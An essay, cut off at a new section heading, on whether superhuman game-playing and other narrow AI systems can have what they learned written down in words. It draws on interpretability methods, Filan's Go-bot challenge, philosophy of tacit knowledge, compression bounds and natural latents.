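# Can narrow AI systems put what they know into words?

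## What a silent expert knows, and what it would mean to write it down

Some AI systems outperform people in a single domain, such as playing chess or Go, predicting the shapes of proteins, or reading medical scans. They are silent experts because they output only moves, scores or predictions and do not state what they have learned. Can anyone put that learning into ordinary words, truthfully and without losing most of it? This is partly a question about machines and partly an old question about skill.

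KataGo, a free program for the board game Go, is a convenient example of a silent expert. It learned by playing against itself, and it plays better than any professional. For any position, it lists candidate moves, each with an estimated probability of winning. It might rate a quiet move on the left side at 61% and the move a professional would choose at 54%. If the professional wants to know why, KataGo can only show the most likely continuation and its estimates along the way. One amateur player has compared this to studying under a master who wins every game but shares no language with the pupil, and thought a weaker teacher who could talk would be better.

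### Where the learning sits

KataGo's estimates come from a neural network, a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers in it. The position goes in as a grid of numbers that record, among other things, whether a black stone, a white stone or nothing stands on each of the board's 361 points. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers, the weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple function. In symbols:

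h′ = f(Wh + b)

Here h is the list of numbers coming in, W and b are weights, and f might simply replace negative values with zero. The list a layer holds while the network processes one input is called an activation. After dozens of layers, the network outputs a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win.

Training sets the weights. The program plays itself repeatedly, and an optimisation procedure adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have brought the outputs closer to how the games went. Nobody writes rules of good play into the weights, and there is no reason to expect any single weight to stand for one. What the network has learned about weak groups or corner fights is spread over millions of weights, which stay the same from one position to the next. The network computes its activations by applying these weights to the current position.

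The architecture does give this some order. In a network like KataGo's, each point's new value at an early layer depends mostly on the points around it, so the early layers can respond only to small shapes. For example, an early layer could detect the "empty triangle", three stones in an L around a vacant point, which Go players learn to see as bad shape. Later layers take in more of the board.

Game programs then add search. Before it moves, KataGo follows many possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate where they lead. Programs of this family typically choose each step of a simulated line by taking the move with the highest value of

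Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result so far of lines through that move, P is the probability the network gave the move at first glance, N counts the visits to the position, n counts the visits to the move, and c is a constant. The formula steers the search towards moves that have done well, and towards moves with a high first-glance probability that the search has barely tried. After hundreds or thousands of lines the program usually plays the move with the most visits.

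The reasons for a move are therefore in two places. Part is stored permanently in the weights, and the rest is in a tree of positions that the program built for this one decision and will soon discard. A phrase like "the corner is weak" might convey the first part, but there may be no shorter way to state the second than to list the variations.

To name what a network's activations represent, researchers often start with a probe, a small model that reads a known concept from them. Suppose the concept is "White's corner group is dead". The researcher collects activations from thousands of positions, labels the group in each one dead or alive, and fits a formula, often a weighted sum, that predicts the label from the activations. If the formula also works on new positions, the activations carry the information. The probe cannot show whether the network uses that information to pick a move.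 It also cannot find a concept that nobody thought to look for.

A sparse autoencoder needs no list of concepts in advance. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation h as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, meaning a list of numbers as long as h, and each a measures how strongly that direction is present. Training penalises both errors in the sum and the use of many directions at once. Each direction in the dictionary is called a feature. To label a feature, a person or a language model looks at the inputs on which it is most active and writes down what they seem to have in common.

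Words come in only at that last step, and errors can arise both there and earlier. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the effort to reverse-engineer networks from their internals, discusses the reconstruction losses. The sum never quite equals the activation, so some of what the network computes is missing before anyone writes a label. The labels can be unreliable too. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott in AI Frontiers, describes a case from the language model BERT. Researchers gathered the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron and saw a clear pattern, but it disappeared when they used a different collection of sentences. Probes and sparse autoencoders can even yield plausible findings in networks with random weights, which have learned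 nothing, so a careful study runs the same method on an untrained network for comparison.

### Filan's challenge

In 2021 Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, challenged readers of an online forum to know literally everything that the best Go bot knows about Go. The bot had to be the current best or statistically hard to distinguish from it, so understanding last year's champion would not count. Filan did offer a "silver medal" for understanding a bot that was the best at any point from then on. People who found the existing bots too opaque could build a more readable one, provided it was just as strong.

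Filan also listed what a winner should be able to do. One task was to say, without playing out the game, how the bot would respond to an unusual strategy, such as an opponent who copies its moves. Another was to write a new program that plays just like the bot without copying its numbers. The challenge appealed partly because Go programs plan, while most work on reading networks had dealt with systems that only perceive. Filan later added that the job would probably take at least ten person-years and that it was not obvious anyone could do it.

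The post drew more than a hundred comments, many of them essentially about the word "know". Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, asked Filan to restate the challenge without it. Ngo defined knowing something as having a mental model that fits reality fairly well and from which one can extract that thing fairly easily. A trained Go network knows a lot about Go in this sense, roughly as a dog knows a lot about running. But turning an athlete's ingrained instincts into a set of propositions seemed wildly unmanageable to Ngo. Filan replied that the propositions could take the form "it's a good idea to do x in case y". Ngo answered that this amounted to reviving the old programme of building AI from explicit rules.

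Another commenter proposed replacing "know" with "predict", so that a person knows what the bot knows if they can predict its every move. But a person could do this perfectly by running a second copy of the bot, without learning anything. If the rules forbid copies and equivalent programs, the task becomes harder than playing at superhuman strength, because the person must also predict the bot's mistakes.

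A complete account of the bot would also have to include its accidental quirks. A second bot trained from a different random starting point will play about as well but choose different moves in many positions, so some of what is in the weights is about Go and some is about this particular bot. A Go player would want only the part about Go. Filan made two demands, to know what the bot knows about Go and to write a program that plays just like it. Only the second requires the quirks, and the thread never fully separated the two.

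A workable definition of "know" is that a system knows something when it computes a quantity that tracks a fact about its domain and affects its output. This doesn't depend on whether the system has a mind. In Go, such facts include who is ahead and which groups are dead, and the quantity that tracks them may or may not have a name.

The more hopeful replies changed the task. A commenter called Nisan liked the goal in a "lazy" sense: a system that would correctly explain any game, move, position or principle as the bot understands it. Nisan thought this was too much knowledge for anyone to hold at once. Paul Christiano, a researcher known for work on training AI from human feedback, described the lazy version as either a system that can answer questions about anything the model knows, or an object, perhaps gigantic, that people can read piece by piece. He was answering an objection about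 endgame tables, the databases that give the true result of every chess position with few pieces. These tables have no evident theory behind them, but they are easy to explain in the lazy sense because each entry is already a readable statement, such as "position X is a win for White".

Nisan also suggested asking whether one could compress the bot's knowledge into something like a one-year training course for professionals. Nisan saw reason for optimism, because the course could leave out whatever in the bot is not knowledge and could build on concepts the professionals already have. Others doubted that there was anything to compress, since the bot's skill might consist of thousands of coefficients with no pattern among them.

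### Four aims and three tests

Much of the disagreement arises because these people wanted different things. A rendering, as used here, is any text meant to convey what a system has learned. Filan asked for a full written account, a rendering that contains everything the system knows about its domain. Nisan and Christiano described answers on demand, where each question gets a true reply but nobody holds the whole account. Another participant would have settled for explanations of single decisions, given by a procedure that nearly always finds a comprehensible reason for any particular move, with the reasons for different moves fitting into one consistent framework. The one-year course is teaching, which uses text only as a means to produce a stronger player.

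Achieving one of these aims does not achieve the others. A full account might be too long for anyone to read. Answers on demand help only people who know what to ask. One commenter thought a Go professional's real contribution would be knowing where to look, and that a massive transcript of the bot's knowledge would be useless to the professional. An explanation of one move can be true but give no information about the next position. A pupil can improve from a lesson even if its stated reasons have nothing to do with how the machine reached its move.

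A rendering can also fail in three ways, and each needs its own test. It may be unfaithful, which means it is plausible, or true of Go, but not true of what the system computes. It may be too long to use. Or a reader may study it and act no better than before. A printout of KataGo's weights is faithful but fails the other two tests. A Go proverb is short and helps beginners, but it may not correspond to anything in the program.

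An explanation can pass all three tests at once, at least on a small scale. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which beat the world's leading professionals in 2016 and 2017, often threw away points late in games it was winning. It maximised its probability of winning, regardless of the margin, so when every candidate move was almost certain to win, nothing favoured the one that kept more points. That explanation is brief, and it is faithful, unlike the separate reasons a commentator could have made up for each odd move. It also lets a reader anticipate a whole class of moves, and it explains why KataGo, whose objective includes a small term for the score, behaves better in such positions. However, the example doesn't show that anyone can read such explanations out of a network, because the engineers chose the objective and the explanation was therefore available before training began.

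### Skill and statement before neural networks

People doubted that skill could be put into words long before there were Go programs. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how from knowing that. He argued that a boy who can recite the rules of chess but cannot make the right moves does not know how to play, while a boy who makes the right moves but cannot cite the rules does. He also argued that skill cannot in general consist of consulting statements, because consulting a statement is itself something one can do well or badly, so it would need a further statement to guide it, and so on without end. If Ryle is right, there may be no propositions behind a skill for the expert to write down. His argument does not rule out an observer describing the skill from outside.

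Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the best-known statement of the idea that we know more than we can tell. One of his examples was the cyclist, who stays upright by steering into each fall along a curve that depends on the speed and the angle of lean. Polanyi could write this rule down as physics, but cyclists do not know it. The rule is true and short, but learning it would not keep a beginner on the bicycle, so it fails the test of whether it helps its reader act better.

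Hendrycks and Hiscott apply Polanyi's remark directly to AI. They write that drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the one beside it, because too many small influences went into the choice. They find it ambitious to expect step-by-step reasons from AI models of similar complexity when people can't give them for their own choices. The comparison is fair as far as complexity goes, but Polanyi's limit concerns what the knower can tell, not what an outsider can find out. Nobody can list the state of a driver's brain, whereas an engineer can record every activation in a network, change one and rerun the calculation. An outsider therefore has far more to work with when studying a network, even if the network may be just as unable to explain its choices.

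In 1988 Donald Michie, one of the founders of British AI research, proposed three grades of machine learner. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a weak learner as one that improves its predictions as it gets data. A strong one also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbolic form. An ultra-strong one communicates the result to people in a form that measurably improves their performance beyond what they could reach unaided. A weak learner can still be very good at its task. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on game-playing programs, puts AlphaGo in the weak class along with most of modern machine learning.

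The top grade is the useful part of the scheme because it requires comprehensibility to be measured in people. A developer's opinion that a text is clear is not evidence, and a reader's opinion is only weak evidence. Experiments have shown why measurement is needed. Lun Ai and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people simple two-player games using rules that a machine had learned. Learners did significantly better than self-taught ones when the rules fell within a "cognitive window", roughly the range of complexity that a person can take in and apply. When the rules fell outside it, they did significantly worse than people with no help, so even a correct explanation can do harm. Fluent explanations can also fail to teach. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) scored people on their predictions, not on how well they felt they had understood,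 and found that explanations written by language models were not yet enough to teach them the strategy under study.

Michie's scheme has two gaps when applied to silent experts. First, it does not cover faithfulness, because the question hardly came up with the systems that first met the top grade. Those programs learned rules in formal logic, and people read the same rules the machine applied. With a neural network, somebody has to produce the text in a separate step, and the text can be wrong about the network. Second, as *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (2023) points out, communication in Michie's scheme runs only from machine to human. A system that answers questions has no natural place on the scale, although people found this version of Filan's goal the easiest to believe in.

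### Microscope AI

AI safety researchers have a practical reason to want this knowledge written down. Unless people can read what a system has learned, they can't check before release whether it has learned the wrong thing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in April 2025 that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that they are right to be.

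A bolder idea is to build powerful systems only to study what they have learned. The fullest description is Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), which reports the thinking of Chris Olah, who then led a team at OpenAI that studied the insides of networks. Olah has called the account pretty accurate and credits the name, microscope AI, to Nick Cammarata. The idea is motivated by the worry that systems which act in the world are the dangerous ones. People would instead train a network to predict, never let it act, inspect it to find out what it knows, and use that knowledge to act themselves. Olah's example is a version of Google Translate that would give users an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the network, rather than just a translation.

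This is the full written account, with an argument that it would improve safety. Olah ranked it the least important of four ways that interpreting neural networks might make AI safer, and agreed that microscopes were unlikely to be competitive with systems that simply act.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, makes that economic point and adds two more. One is that looking inside networks had taught people almost nothing new about the world. Researchers who probed the chess program AlphaZero searched for concepts that an existing chess engine already used, so the method could not have produced a new one. Segerie notes that Go players do learn from Go programs, but by watching how the programs play and evaluate positions, never by reading their weights. That was a fair summary in August 2023, but it is the part of the case most vulnerable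 to later experiments. Segerie has since conceded that some of the post's claims no longer hold and has become more hopeful about the field, largely because of sparse autoencoders.

The remaining objection is that discovery takes agency. A search engine will find a fact that is already written down, but somebody usually has to experiment or explore to get one that isn't, and a system that explores is no longer a microscope. For Go this seems to me the weakest of the three objections, because the program does all its exploring in games against itself. Once training is over, researchers can study the network without connecting it to anything. The objection is stronger in medicine or biology, where somebody has to run experiments outside the computer to get the missing facts.

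These arguments rest on a disagreement about how long the explanation would be. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce a model of several terabytes to a paragraph, but Olah never proposed anything that short. In Hubinger's account, Olah expects that with enough labour researchers could turn a network back into code that people can understand, and that the code might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. One of Olah's colleagues gave a testable definition of a "faithful" version, as one that could replace the original network with no loss of accuracy. The kernel runs to millions of lines, and hardly anyone reads all of it. Its maintainers each know some part well and look up the rest when they need it, so even if Olah is right, people would consult the result rather than read it through.

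## Theory: how long a faithful description has to be

How long a full written account of a chess or Go program has to be is partly a mathematical question about compression. A file of a million A's can be compressed to the instruction "print A a million times". A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs x and then stops. Switching to another programming language changes K(x) by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the two.

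Some strings must be incompressible because there are too few short programs to describe them all. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter strings that could serve as programs, so at least one n-bit string has no shorter description. Fewer than one in a thousand n-bit strings have a description more than ten bits shorter. The counting argument doesn't show which strings are incompressible, and no procedure can compute K(x) for every string x. Finding a short program proves that a string is compressible, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is incompressible.

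In the thread under Filan's challenge, a commenter called interstice used this idea to argue against the hope of a full account. Interstice suggested that much of a Go program's knowledge could be a weighted sum of some 20,000 features of the board that predicts who will win. The weights need not have any shorter description, because they may just be the numbers that happen to predict best. At one weight per line and forty lines to a page, the sum would fill only 500 pages, plus the definitions of the features, but a player would have to add up thousands of terms to judge a single position.

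### A ceiling for one chess network

We can make a rough calculation for a real network. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) describe a chess network with 243 million parameters, the numbers that training sets. They trained it on 500 million games that an earlier network had played against itself. The design is still current. *Chessformer* (2026) presents a later version that is stronger than the networks the chess engine Leela was using when it beat its main rival, Stockfish.

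Converting a model's parameter count into a number of books requires knowing how much each parameter can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on invented biographies. They chose every birth date, university and employer at random, so they could calculate how many bits the facts contained and, from a model's accuracy, how many bits it must have stored. Models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and one bit when it appeared 100 times.

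One also needs the information in an English word. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), which measures the length of technical descriptions written in English, allows ten bits per word, enough to pick one word from a controlled vocabulary of 875. With books of 100,000 words, the sum is:

243 million × 2 bits ÷ 10 bits per word ≈ 49 million words ≈ 490 books

Someone who read a book a week would finish in a little over nine years.

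Both inputs are uncertain. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured 3.6 bits per parameter, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 in another family of networks. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) cites values from 11.82 bits per word, an early estimate by Claude Shannon, down to 4.55, which a language model achieved. Combining the extremes gives a range of about 160 to 1,900 books. The capacity figures all come from networks that memorised facts or random data, and a chess network may store what it learns quite differently.

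The result is an upper limit because it assumes that the network is full and that everything in it is worth writing down. Random facts have no pattern, so a network has to store them one at a time, but chess has patterns, and an author could state a rule once even if the network holds many overlapping versions of it. Some of the stored bits will also encode quirks of this network rather than knowledge of chess.

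The two-bit figure could be too low. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier studies trained too briefly and tuned their models too little. They showed small networks each fact up to 40,000 times and found that the width a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But their parameter count leaves out the table with an entry for every entity. That table grows along with the facts, so the saving is smaller than the result suggests. No training method can make a network hold more information than the file that stores it, which at 16 bits per parameter is about 3,900 books.

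This also assumes that these books contain no wasted words. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together have 20.5 billion words and contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or under 0.7 bits per word. A chess library written at that density would fill more than 7,000 volumes.

A strong chess player can take up far less space than the ceiling allows. Monroe and Chalmers also trained a version with 6 million parameters, which by the same arithmetic comes to 12 books. When both networks play their first choice without any search, the small one is about 240 points weaker on the Elo scale of playing strength, so it should score roughly one point in five against the large one. It solves 65% of a set of chess puzzles, compared with 93.5% for the large one. Because the small network is a separate player, its 12 books would not be a faithful description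 of the large one. But its performance suggests that a good deal of chess skill fits into a fortieth of the space.

### Short descriptions that take too long to use

Kolmogorov complexity gives a very different answer for networks that learn from self-play. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, learned from the rules without using any human games. The rules and the training procedure are short, so a short program could contain both, along with the starting value for the random-number generator. That program would eventually output the trained weights, so K(weights) is at most the program's length, however large the network is. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) treat this as a paradox, because AlphaZero plays better than any person but learned almost nothing by the standard definitions.

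The same reasoning undermines the literal version of interstice's claim. "The weights that best predict the winner from these features" is a short description of the weights, but it doesn't help anyone who lacks the time to compute them.

A sensible measure of length therefore has to limit the reader's time. Computer scientists write this as

Kᵗ(x) = the length of the shortest program that outputs x within t steps

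As t shrinks, Kᵗ(x) can only stay the same or grow. A printout of the weights is much longer than the training program and much faster to run, but still far too slow for a person to use. The large chess network needs 12.8 billion arithmetic operations to evaluate one position, so a reader doing one operation a second would take about 400 years. The small network would take nearly seven years. A useful book would have to let its reader reach a decision in minutes, and the figures above don't show how long such a book would be, or whether one could exist at full playing strength.

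Finzi and colleagues build the time limit into their definition of information. For an observer with a fixed amount of computation, they look for the model that gives the shortest total description of some data, counting both the model and whatever it fails to predict. The size of that model measures how much structure the observer can learn, which they call epiplexity. The rest of the description is noise to that observer. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited time needs only the rules, but a limited one does better by learning the recurring shapes and how they move, which are not stated in the rules.

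Chess concepts look much like those shapes. The concept of a trapped piece is not in the rules, and a player who could search every continuation would not need it. The paper gives a rough way to estimate epiplexity from the curve of a network's errors during training, as the area between the curve and its final level. Applying this method to a chess network would replace the capacity ceiling with an estimate of how much the network had actually learned.

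### Must a powerful predictor be complex?

One theorem appears to show that strong systems can't have short descriptions. Shane Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), considered programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that any predictor able to learn every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

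The proof constructs, for any predictor p, a sequence in which each digit is the opposite of what p predicts, so p is wrong at every step. The program that generates this sequence is p with a few extra lines, so the sequence is hardly more complex than p. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence about as complex as itself, and a predictor that can learn to predict every sequence of complexity up to n must have a complexity of at least n. Legg also showed that a complexity only slightly above n is enough.

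The theorem is about learning every sequence up to a given complexity, which no chess or Go program has to do. A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always guesses zero will eventually be right about any sequence that ends in zeros, however complicated its beginning. Legg also proved that a single simple predictor learns every sequence whose nth digit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore practically impossible to compute, so a game that a computer can play doesn't produce them.

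That simple predictor runs all short programs for an exponentially growing time, so it is useless in practice. Here too, the shorter description is slower to run. A trained network is large at least partly because it has to produce answers quickly, and Legg's theorem does not account for speed because it allows the predictor unlimited time.

### Trading length against error

An account that is allowed some mistakes can be shorter. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, turns this into a formal trade-off. An AI system is a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation is another function g that imitates it. An explanation counts as interpretable if K(g) is at most k, where k stands for what a person can take in. Rao then defines two quantities:

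ε(k) = the smallest error that any explanation of length k or less can achieve

κ(δ) = the shortest length at which some explanation has an error of δ or less

The error can be an average over the inputs that occur in practice or the worst error on any input.

With no error allowed, the shortest explanation is as long as the shortest program for the system itself, so κ(0) = K(f). Rao's main theorem is that any explanation shorter than K(f) by more than a fixed amount must differ from the system on at least one input. The theorem doesn't guarantee more than one difference, and chess has more than 10⁴⁰ possible positions, so a book that disagreed with the network about only one of them would still be a very good explanation. K(f) also allows unlimited running time, so for a network trained by self-play it is no greater than the length of the training program, and the theorem rules out very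 little.

Rao gets longer descriptions for smooth functions, whose output changes at a limited rate as the input changes. Such a function can be described by dividing the input space into small cells and listing one value for each. If ten steps along each dimension are fine enough, two dimensions need 100 cells and 64 dimensions need 10⁶⁴. Rao concludes that explanations grow exponentially with the number of inputs. But the construction shows only that such a list is sufficient, not that it is necessary. For example, a function that always gives the same output is smooth and takes one line to describe. Some smooth functions do need enormous lists, but Rao gives no reason to think that a trained network is one of them.

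The length of a faithful description also depends on which inputs actually occur. Rao shows that if data with 1,000 dimensions lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, the exponent in the bound is 10. Positions from real games are a small, orderly fraction of all legal positions, so a description that covered only those could be far shorter than one that covered every legal position.

Even knowledge with no pattern can be partly described. Rao claims that for a random yes-or-no function, any description even slightly shorter than the full table of answers must be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This is false as stated, because one could write down three quarters of the table, guess the rest, and be wrong on only about an eighth of inputs. The proof works only for descriptions shorter than about 18% of the table. If a Go program's 20,000 weights really have no pattern, shortening the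 list of weights reduces accuracy gradually.

Rao argues that the length needed to explain a single decision grows only with the logarithm of the size of the neighbourhood the explanation has to cover. The argument holds when the neighbourhood is so small that the output barely changes, because a single value then describes the output. For larger neighbourhoods, the proof relies on a list of values but does not count the list's length. In chess, even the smallest change to a position can change the output too much for a single value to describe it. In one position that Monroe and Chalmers show, their large network gives a probability of 37% to a pawn move that traps a white rook. When they remove one white pawn, the trap no longer works and the probability drops below 5%. A single value can't describe both outputs, but the sentence "the move traps the rook, provided the pawn is there" covers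 both positions.

That sentence is short only for someone who knows what a trapped rook is. Information theory measures this with K(x|y), the length of the shortest program that produces x when y is already available. A text for a grandmaster could be much shorter than one for a beginner. Rao's definitions don't account for the reader's prior knowledge. They also treat an explanation as a fixed function, which excludes a system that answers questions one at a time. Rao lists interactive explanations as an open problem, along with finding measures closer to human thinking.

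### The cost of finding one reason

A short reason may exist and still be very hard to find. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies how much computation finding one takes. Its example is a journal whose software rejects a paper. The editor might tell the author the smallest change that would have led to acceptance, or might give a sufficient reason, such as that any paper with more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points is rejected whatever else it contains. The study compares three kinds of model, all with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output.

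| Question about one decision | Decision tree | Weighted sum | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change that would reverse it? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of features that guarantees it? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Does this particular set of features guarantee it? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| How many inputs with these features get a yes? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

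"Fast" means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The other entries are classes of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Most computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a decision is hardest for neural networks, as expected. It is NP-complete for decision trees, which is surprising because people often consider them the most readable kind of model. For a weighted sum, the task is easy. A computer ranks the features by how strongly each supports the decision, then takes them from the top until the remaining ones could not overturn it. If interstice's 20,000 features were yes-or-no properties, a computer could quickly find an exact smallest reason for every decision the sum made. That reason might still be too long to read. If all the weights were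 equal and the decision went by majority, it would have to include about 10,000 features.

These are worst-case results. Explaining a neural network's output is hard in general because someone can build a network to encode any logical puzzle, and explaining that network's output means solving the puzzle. Nobody has shown that training on chess games produces networks of that kind. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that they focus on worst cases and on single decisions, not on what a model has learned overall. A reason slightly longer than the shortest one might also be much easier to find.

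Sufficient reasons are also stricter than the reasons chess players give. A coach who says "this move traps the rook" tacitly assumes that other things are equal, but the formal definition does not allow that assumption. Trapping the rook does not guarantee that the network will choose the move, because if a checkmate were added elsewhere on the board, the network should prefer it. A sufficient reason might therefore have to mention nearly every square.

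### Yampolskiy's stronger claim

Roman Yampolskiy goes further than any of these theorems in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He claims that advanced AI is unexplainable, meaning that for certain decisions no explanation can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible. He also claims that it is incomprehensible, meaning that for certain decisions no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation. He accepts that simple systems in restricted domains, such as a program for noughts and crosses, are both explainable and comprehensible.

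According to the compression argument, an explanation has to be simpler than the model but keep everything relevant to the decision, which may be impossible because some strings can't be shortened without loss. An exact report would be "just a copy" of the network. In Yampolskiy's example, a lender's network uses a hundred facts about an applicant. An explanation that gives only the two most important is inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed.

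The work of Barceló and colleagues offers a reply to the lending example. Suppose that two facts, say a recent bankruptcy and no income, guarantee a refusal whatever the other 98 are. An explanation that names only those two gives a completely accurate reason why the answer had to be no, even though the network also did arithmetic with the rest. It leaves out how the network computed the answer, but an applicant may not need that. The compression argument has a similar gap. Counting shows that some strings are incompressible, but not that the decisions of trained systems are among them.

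Yampolskiy repeats another argument in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), that no human could fully understand some other minds because a human mind has a finite number of possible states and those minds have far more. This is a fair objection to the idea that one person could hold a whole system in mind at once, but not to the answers on demand that Nisan and Christiano described.

Yampolskiy's claims are hard to refute outright because they concern only "certain decisions". He may well be right about some chess moves, which probably have no justification shorter than a huge tree of variations. How common such moves are is an empirical question. Yampolskiy also argues that some ideas may be beyond human intelligence, as quantum physics is beyond a small child. This argument does not depend on length, and he supports it mainly with analogies to children and entrance exams. But if a system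 does rely on ideas that people lack, even a short, accurate description of it could be unintelligible to them, and measuring the description's length would not reveal the problem.

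## Theory: whether the system's concepts have counterparts in ours

A short description of a system's concept can fail to explain it because no existing word fits. Suppose one number inside a Go network goes up in a few thousand positions and the program plays differently whenever it does, but professionals who study those positions can't see what they have in common. An engineer can identify the number in a dozen words by giving its layer and its place in the activation, but that doesn't help a player. A longer text would help only if its author could build the concept from ones that players already have.

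Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that the idea of a set of concepts wholly untranslatable into ours makes no sense. Such concepts would belong to a language that was largely true but that nobody could translate. Davidson thought people have no grasp of truth apart from translation, because they can state what makes a foreign sentence true only in their own language. He also argued that an interpreter must start by assuming that a speaker is right about most things, since otherwise there is no way to match the speaker's sentences to circumstances. Anyone who succeeds in interpreting a speaker has therefore found broad agreement and could not conclude that the speaker's concepts were radically different. Davidson accepted smaller gaps, in which one language has a simple predicate that no predicate in another matches, and thought people can make sense of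 them when most of the translation works. The unexplained number in the Go network could be a gap of this kind. The argument is also about speakers, who hold sentences true, whereas a silent expert has no sentences to interpret.

### Natural latents

Two predictors can make the same predictions about everything observable and still use different internal quantities. One forecaster of coin flips might store the coin's probability of heads, another the odds, and a third the complete record of past flips. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call these quantities latent variables and ask when one predictor's latent variables must be computable from the other's.

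They imagine two predictors, Alice and Bob, and two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, such as two batches of flips of the same coin. Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of outcomes. Alice's latent is A and Bob's is B. Both latents must satisfy mediation, which means that they account for everything the two parts have in common. For Bob's latent:

P(X₁, X₂ | B) = P(X₁ | B) · P(X₂ | B)

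If Bob doesn't know the coin's bias, many heads in the first batch should make him expect more heads in the second. Once he knows the bias, he can learn nothing further about the second batch from the first.

The other condition, redundancy, applies only to Alice's latent. Each part of the world must be enough to determine it without the other:

A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A latent that satisfies both conditions is called natural. One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to determine the temperature of the whole, and once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give almost no further information about a distant one.

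If A is natural, it is a function of Bob's latent B, whichever latent he uses. Given B, X₁ and X₂ are independent by mediation, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are also independent. By redundancy, those two values are always equal. Independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant, so B determines their common value, which is A.

Under these assumptions, natural latents are also the only ones for which translation is guaranteed. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. The guarantee must hold for every latent Bob could choose, including this one, so Alice's latent must be computable from X₁ alone. By the same reasoning, it must also be computable from X₂ alone.

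In practice the conditions usually hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who has a coin and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias satisfies mediation exactly. The majority side in the first batch nearly satisfies redundancy, because the second batch almost always has the same majority. Someone who sees only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, where an even chance would be one bit.

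A rough calculation gives the same figure. A thousand flips reveal the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in real doubt only if the bias lies between 0.47 and 0.53. That is 6% of coins, each with about one bit of uncertainty. The approximate version of the theorem then gives

uncertainty about M given B ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

So anyone who knows the bias, the odds, or any other quantity that mediates between the batches can nearly always name the majority side.

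M is not itself natural, because it doesn't distinguish a coin that slightly favours heads from one that strongly favours them, and the two batches share information about how strong the bias is. The exact bias has the opposite fault, since no finite number of flips determines all its decimals. Rounding the bias brings it closer to redundancy but further from mediation. The coarse concept "this coin favours heads" therefore has a firmer guarantee than the precise probability.

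Much of what a game program learns probably doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. A player's strength roughly meets them, because any fifty of the player's games reveal it. Whether a particular trap works may not, because if the trap needs a rook on one wing and a pawn on the other, neither half of the board alone shows whether it works. The 20,000 patternless weights that interstice imagined would also fail if each weight concerns only its own feature and nothing else in the game carries the same information. Knowledge that fails the conditions may still be translatable, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

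The premise that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is a bigger obstacle for a superhuman system. A grandmaster and a chess engine disagree about who is likely to win, and the grandmaster's concepts don't account for all the regularities the engine has learned. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the knowledge that makes the engine stronger. It also doesn't limit how complicated the function from B to A is, so a translation could exist but be far too long to use.

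### Whether networks converge

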